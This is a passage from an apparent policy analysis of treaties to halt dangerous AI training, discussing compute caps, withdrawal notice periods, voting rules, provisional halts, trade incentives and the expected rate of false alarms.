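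An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), would also stop dangerous AI development by limiting computation, and borrows some principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to Scholefield and colleagues, it sets the limit at 10²¹ operations and has its members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. A year is a long time to leave such a limit unchanged, because by an estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. After two years, an unchanged limit would therefore permit models as capable as those that once needed about nine times as much computation.

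### Would the leading AI countries join, or stay?

Any rule that makes a finding easier to reach also makes it easier to outvote the countries with the most to lose from a halt. Those countries could refuse to join, or join only if they get a veto. Even with an excellent voting rule, the body might then have no authority over the countries whose decisions matter.

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A body that could halt American training by majority vote would be a clear example of what he rejected. China has been warmer towards international institutions. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, but he did not suggest giving it the power to stop anyone's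 training. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

Governments can change their minds, and the proposal by Scher and colleagues is meant for a time when they have. But even a frightened government might prefer an agreement with its main rival to a vote among 41 countries. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They gave no other body a role in judging whether they kept to the agreement.

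A member can withdraw from the Chemical Weapons Convention on 90 days' notice if it decides that its supreme interests are at risk. The BWC also leaves that judgement to the member. In the previous section's hypothetical case, other states request a finding on 8 March 2027. If the host state gave notice that day under a 90-day clause, it would be out of the treaty on 6 June, two months before the new assessment arrived and five months before the Council voted.

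Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, which would keep the host bound until March 2028, four months after that vote. During the notice period, the departing state would also have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. A government leaving to train more powerful models would be unlikely to do this willingly, so the draft again relies on the threat of protective action. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, but do not include them in the draft.

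A government can weaken a body by withholding money as well as by withdrawing. On 23 November 2026 the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget. According to Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, the shortfall arose largely because the United States had not paid its share, and the OPCW might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. The United States does not appear to be punishing the OPCW for a vote, but the episode shows how dependent an inspectorate can be on one government. An AI body that relied on the United States and China for its money, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would be even more exposed.

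Past behaviour is mixed evidence of how likely a walkout would be. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019, after other members voted down its proposal to resume commercial whaling. President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO in January 2025, although the organisation could not force it to do anything. But Russia has stayed in the OPCW despite losing many votes and four elections to the Council, and no country has left the Chemical Weapons Convention. Ebo and Prizeman also see a trend towards disarmament talks that permit a vote, so not every government insists on a veto.

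The Russian example offers limited reassurance, because no OPCW vote closed a major Russian industry. Members might likewise comply with an AI body while it issued reports and ordered inspections, then leave the first time it halted training at a leading company. If one host country left and the others kept their promise to stop, the country that left would gain the lead, and the others would soon want to resume training too.

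### Ways to keep them in

Negotiators could give more voting power to the countries with the most at stake. The original Montreal Protocol did this in 1987 by requiring the two-thirds majority to include countries responsible for at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals. For AI, votes might depend on a country's share of computing power. But if one country held 40% of the votes, the others could not reach two-thirds without it. Weighted votes would make the agreement more acceptable to the United States and China by restoring most of the veto the new rule was supposed to remove.

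The double majority that replaced the Montreal rule has the same difficulty. Requiring a majority of the countries that host frontier developers would work if there were ten such countries, but if there were only two, both would have to agree.

Another option is an automatic trigger. Governments would agree on a measurable limit in advance, and the duty to halt would apply without a vote once an inspector recorded that a company had reached it. This appeals to governments that fear being outvoted, since they would know the limit when they joined. They could still dispute the measurement, and a fixed limit becomes weaker as training methods improve. To address this, the treaty could lower the limit by two-thirds each year unless members voted to keep it. That would be another reverse vote, but it would be less contentious than a vote on whether a particular company had to stop.

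Short provisional halts are more promising when a case is already in dispute. An independent evaluator's warning would stop the training run for 30 days, unless the deciding body extended the halt. No government would have to trust the others with open-ended power over its companies. At the rate assumed in the previous section, about one comparable model would appear elsewhere during the 30 days, so the halted company would fall somewhat behind but probably keep its place in the market.

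However, thirty days would rarely be enough to resolve the dispute. METR took twelve weeks to assess Anthropic, even with the company's cooperation. If the halt lapsed before the new results came in, the host state would only have to wait. But if the evaluator could renew it indefinitely, a provisional halt could become permanent without anyone having found that the condition was met. A workable compromise might be to let a warning trigger one 30-day halt, which would continue for two more months unless the deciding body voted to end it. After that, the halt would end unless the body voted to continue it. This would give evaluators about as long as METR needed, so the body could see their results before making the harder decision to extend the halt.

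Trade restrictions could make it more expensive for a country to stay outside an agreement. The Montreal Protocol banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined. Scholefield and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Robert Trager and others, in which an international organisation would certify countries that met AI safety standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. They think that access to markets and shared benefits are the most promising incentives. These would probably work better on a country that buys chips than on one that controls their supply. The United States and China are more likely to accept a halt because both would stop at the same time and could check on each other than because of trade incentives.

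### What false alarms would cost

A reverse vote makes a false alarm particularly hard to stop, because at least 31 of the Council's 41 members must vote against the halt. If each member independently has an 80% chance of doing so, the chance of reaching 31 votes is 82%, so almost one false alarm in five would still lead to a halt. If each member has a 50% chance, the Council would stop fewer than one false alarm in a thousand.

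Warnings from a good test can also be wrong quite often. Suppose that 5 in every 100 models meet the halt condition, and that a test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the others. Among 100 models, the test would flag an average of 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the warnings would be false. With about ten comparable models appearing worldwide each year, an automatic halt would stop roughly one harmless model a year.

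Requiring warnings from two evaluators would make a smaller share of halts mistaken. If their errors were independent, they would both flag about 4 of the dangerous models and 1 of the harmless ones, so only a fifth of the halts would be mistaken. But this rule would miss 19% of the dangerous models instead of 10%. The improvement would be smaller if both evaluators used the same kind of test, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

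These figures assume honest evaluators. A government whose companies were behind could raise repeated alarms. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this partly by letting the Council review whether each request is abusive. An AI agreement could limit how many times a year each state may trigger a halt, as Scher and colleagues limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country. It could also require a report from an evaluator that the requesting state does not control before the countdown begins.

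A treaty could compensate a company if the training it was made to halt turned out to be harmless. That would make governments more careful about triggering a halt and companies more willing to accept one, but compensating a leading developer for a month's halt could cost many times the OPCW's annual budget. States would have to agree on who pays before the first halt, since few would volunteer after a mistake.
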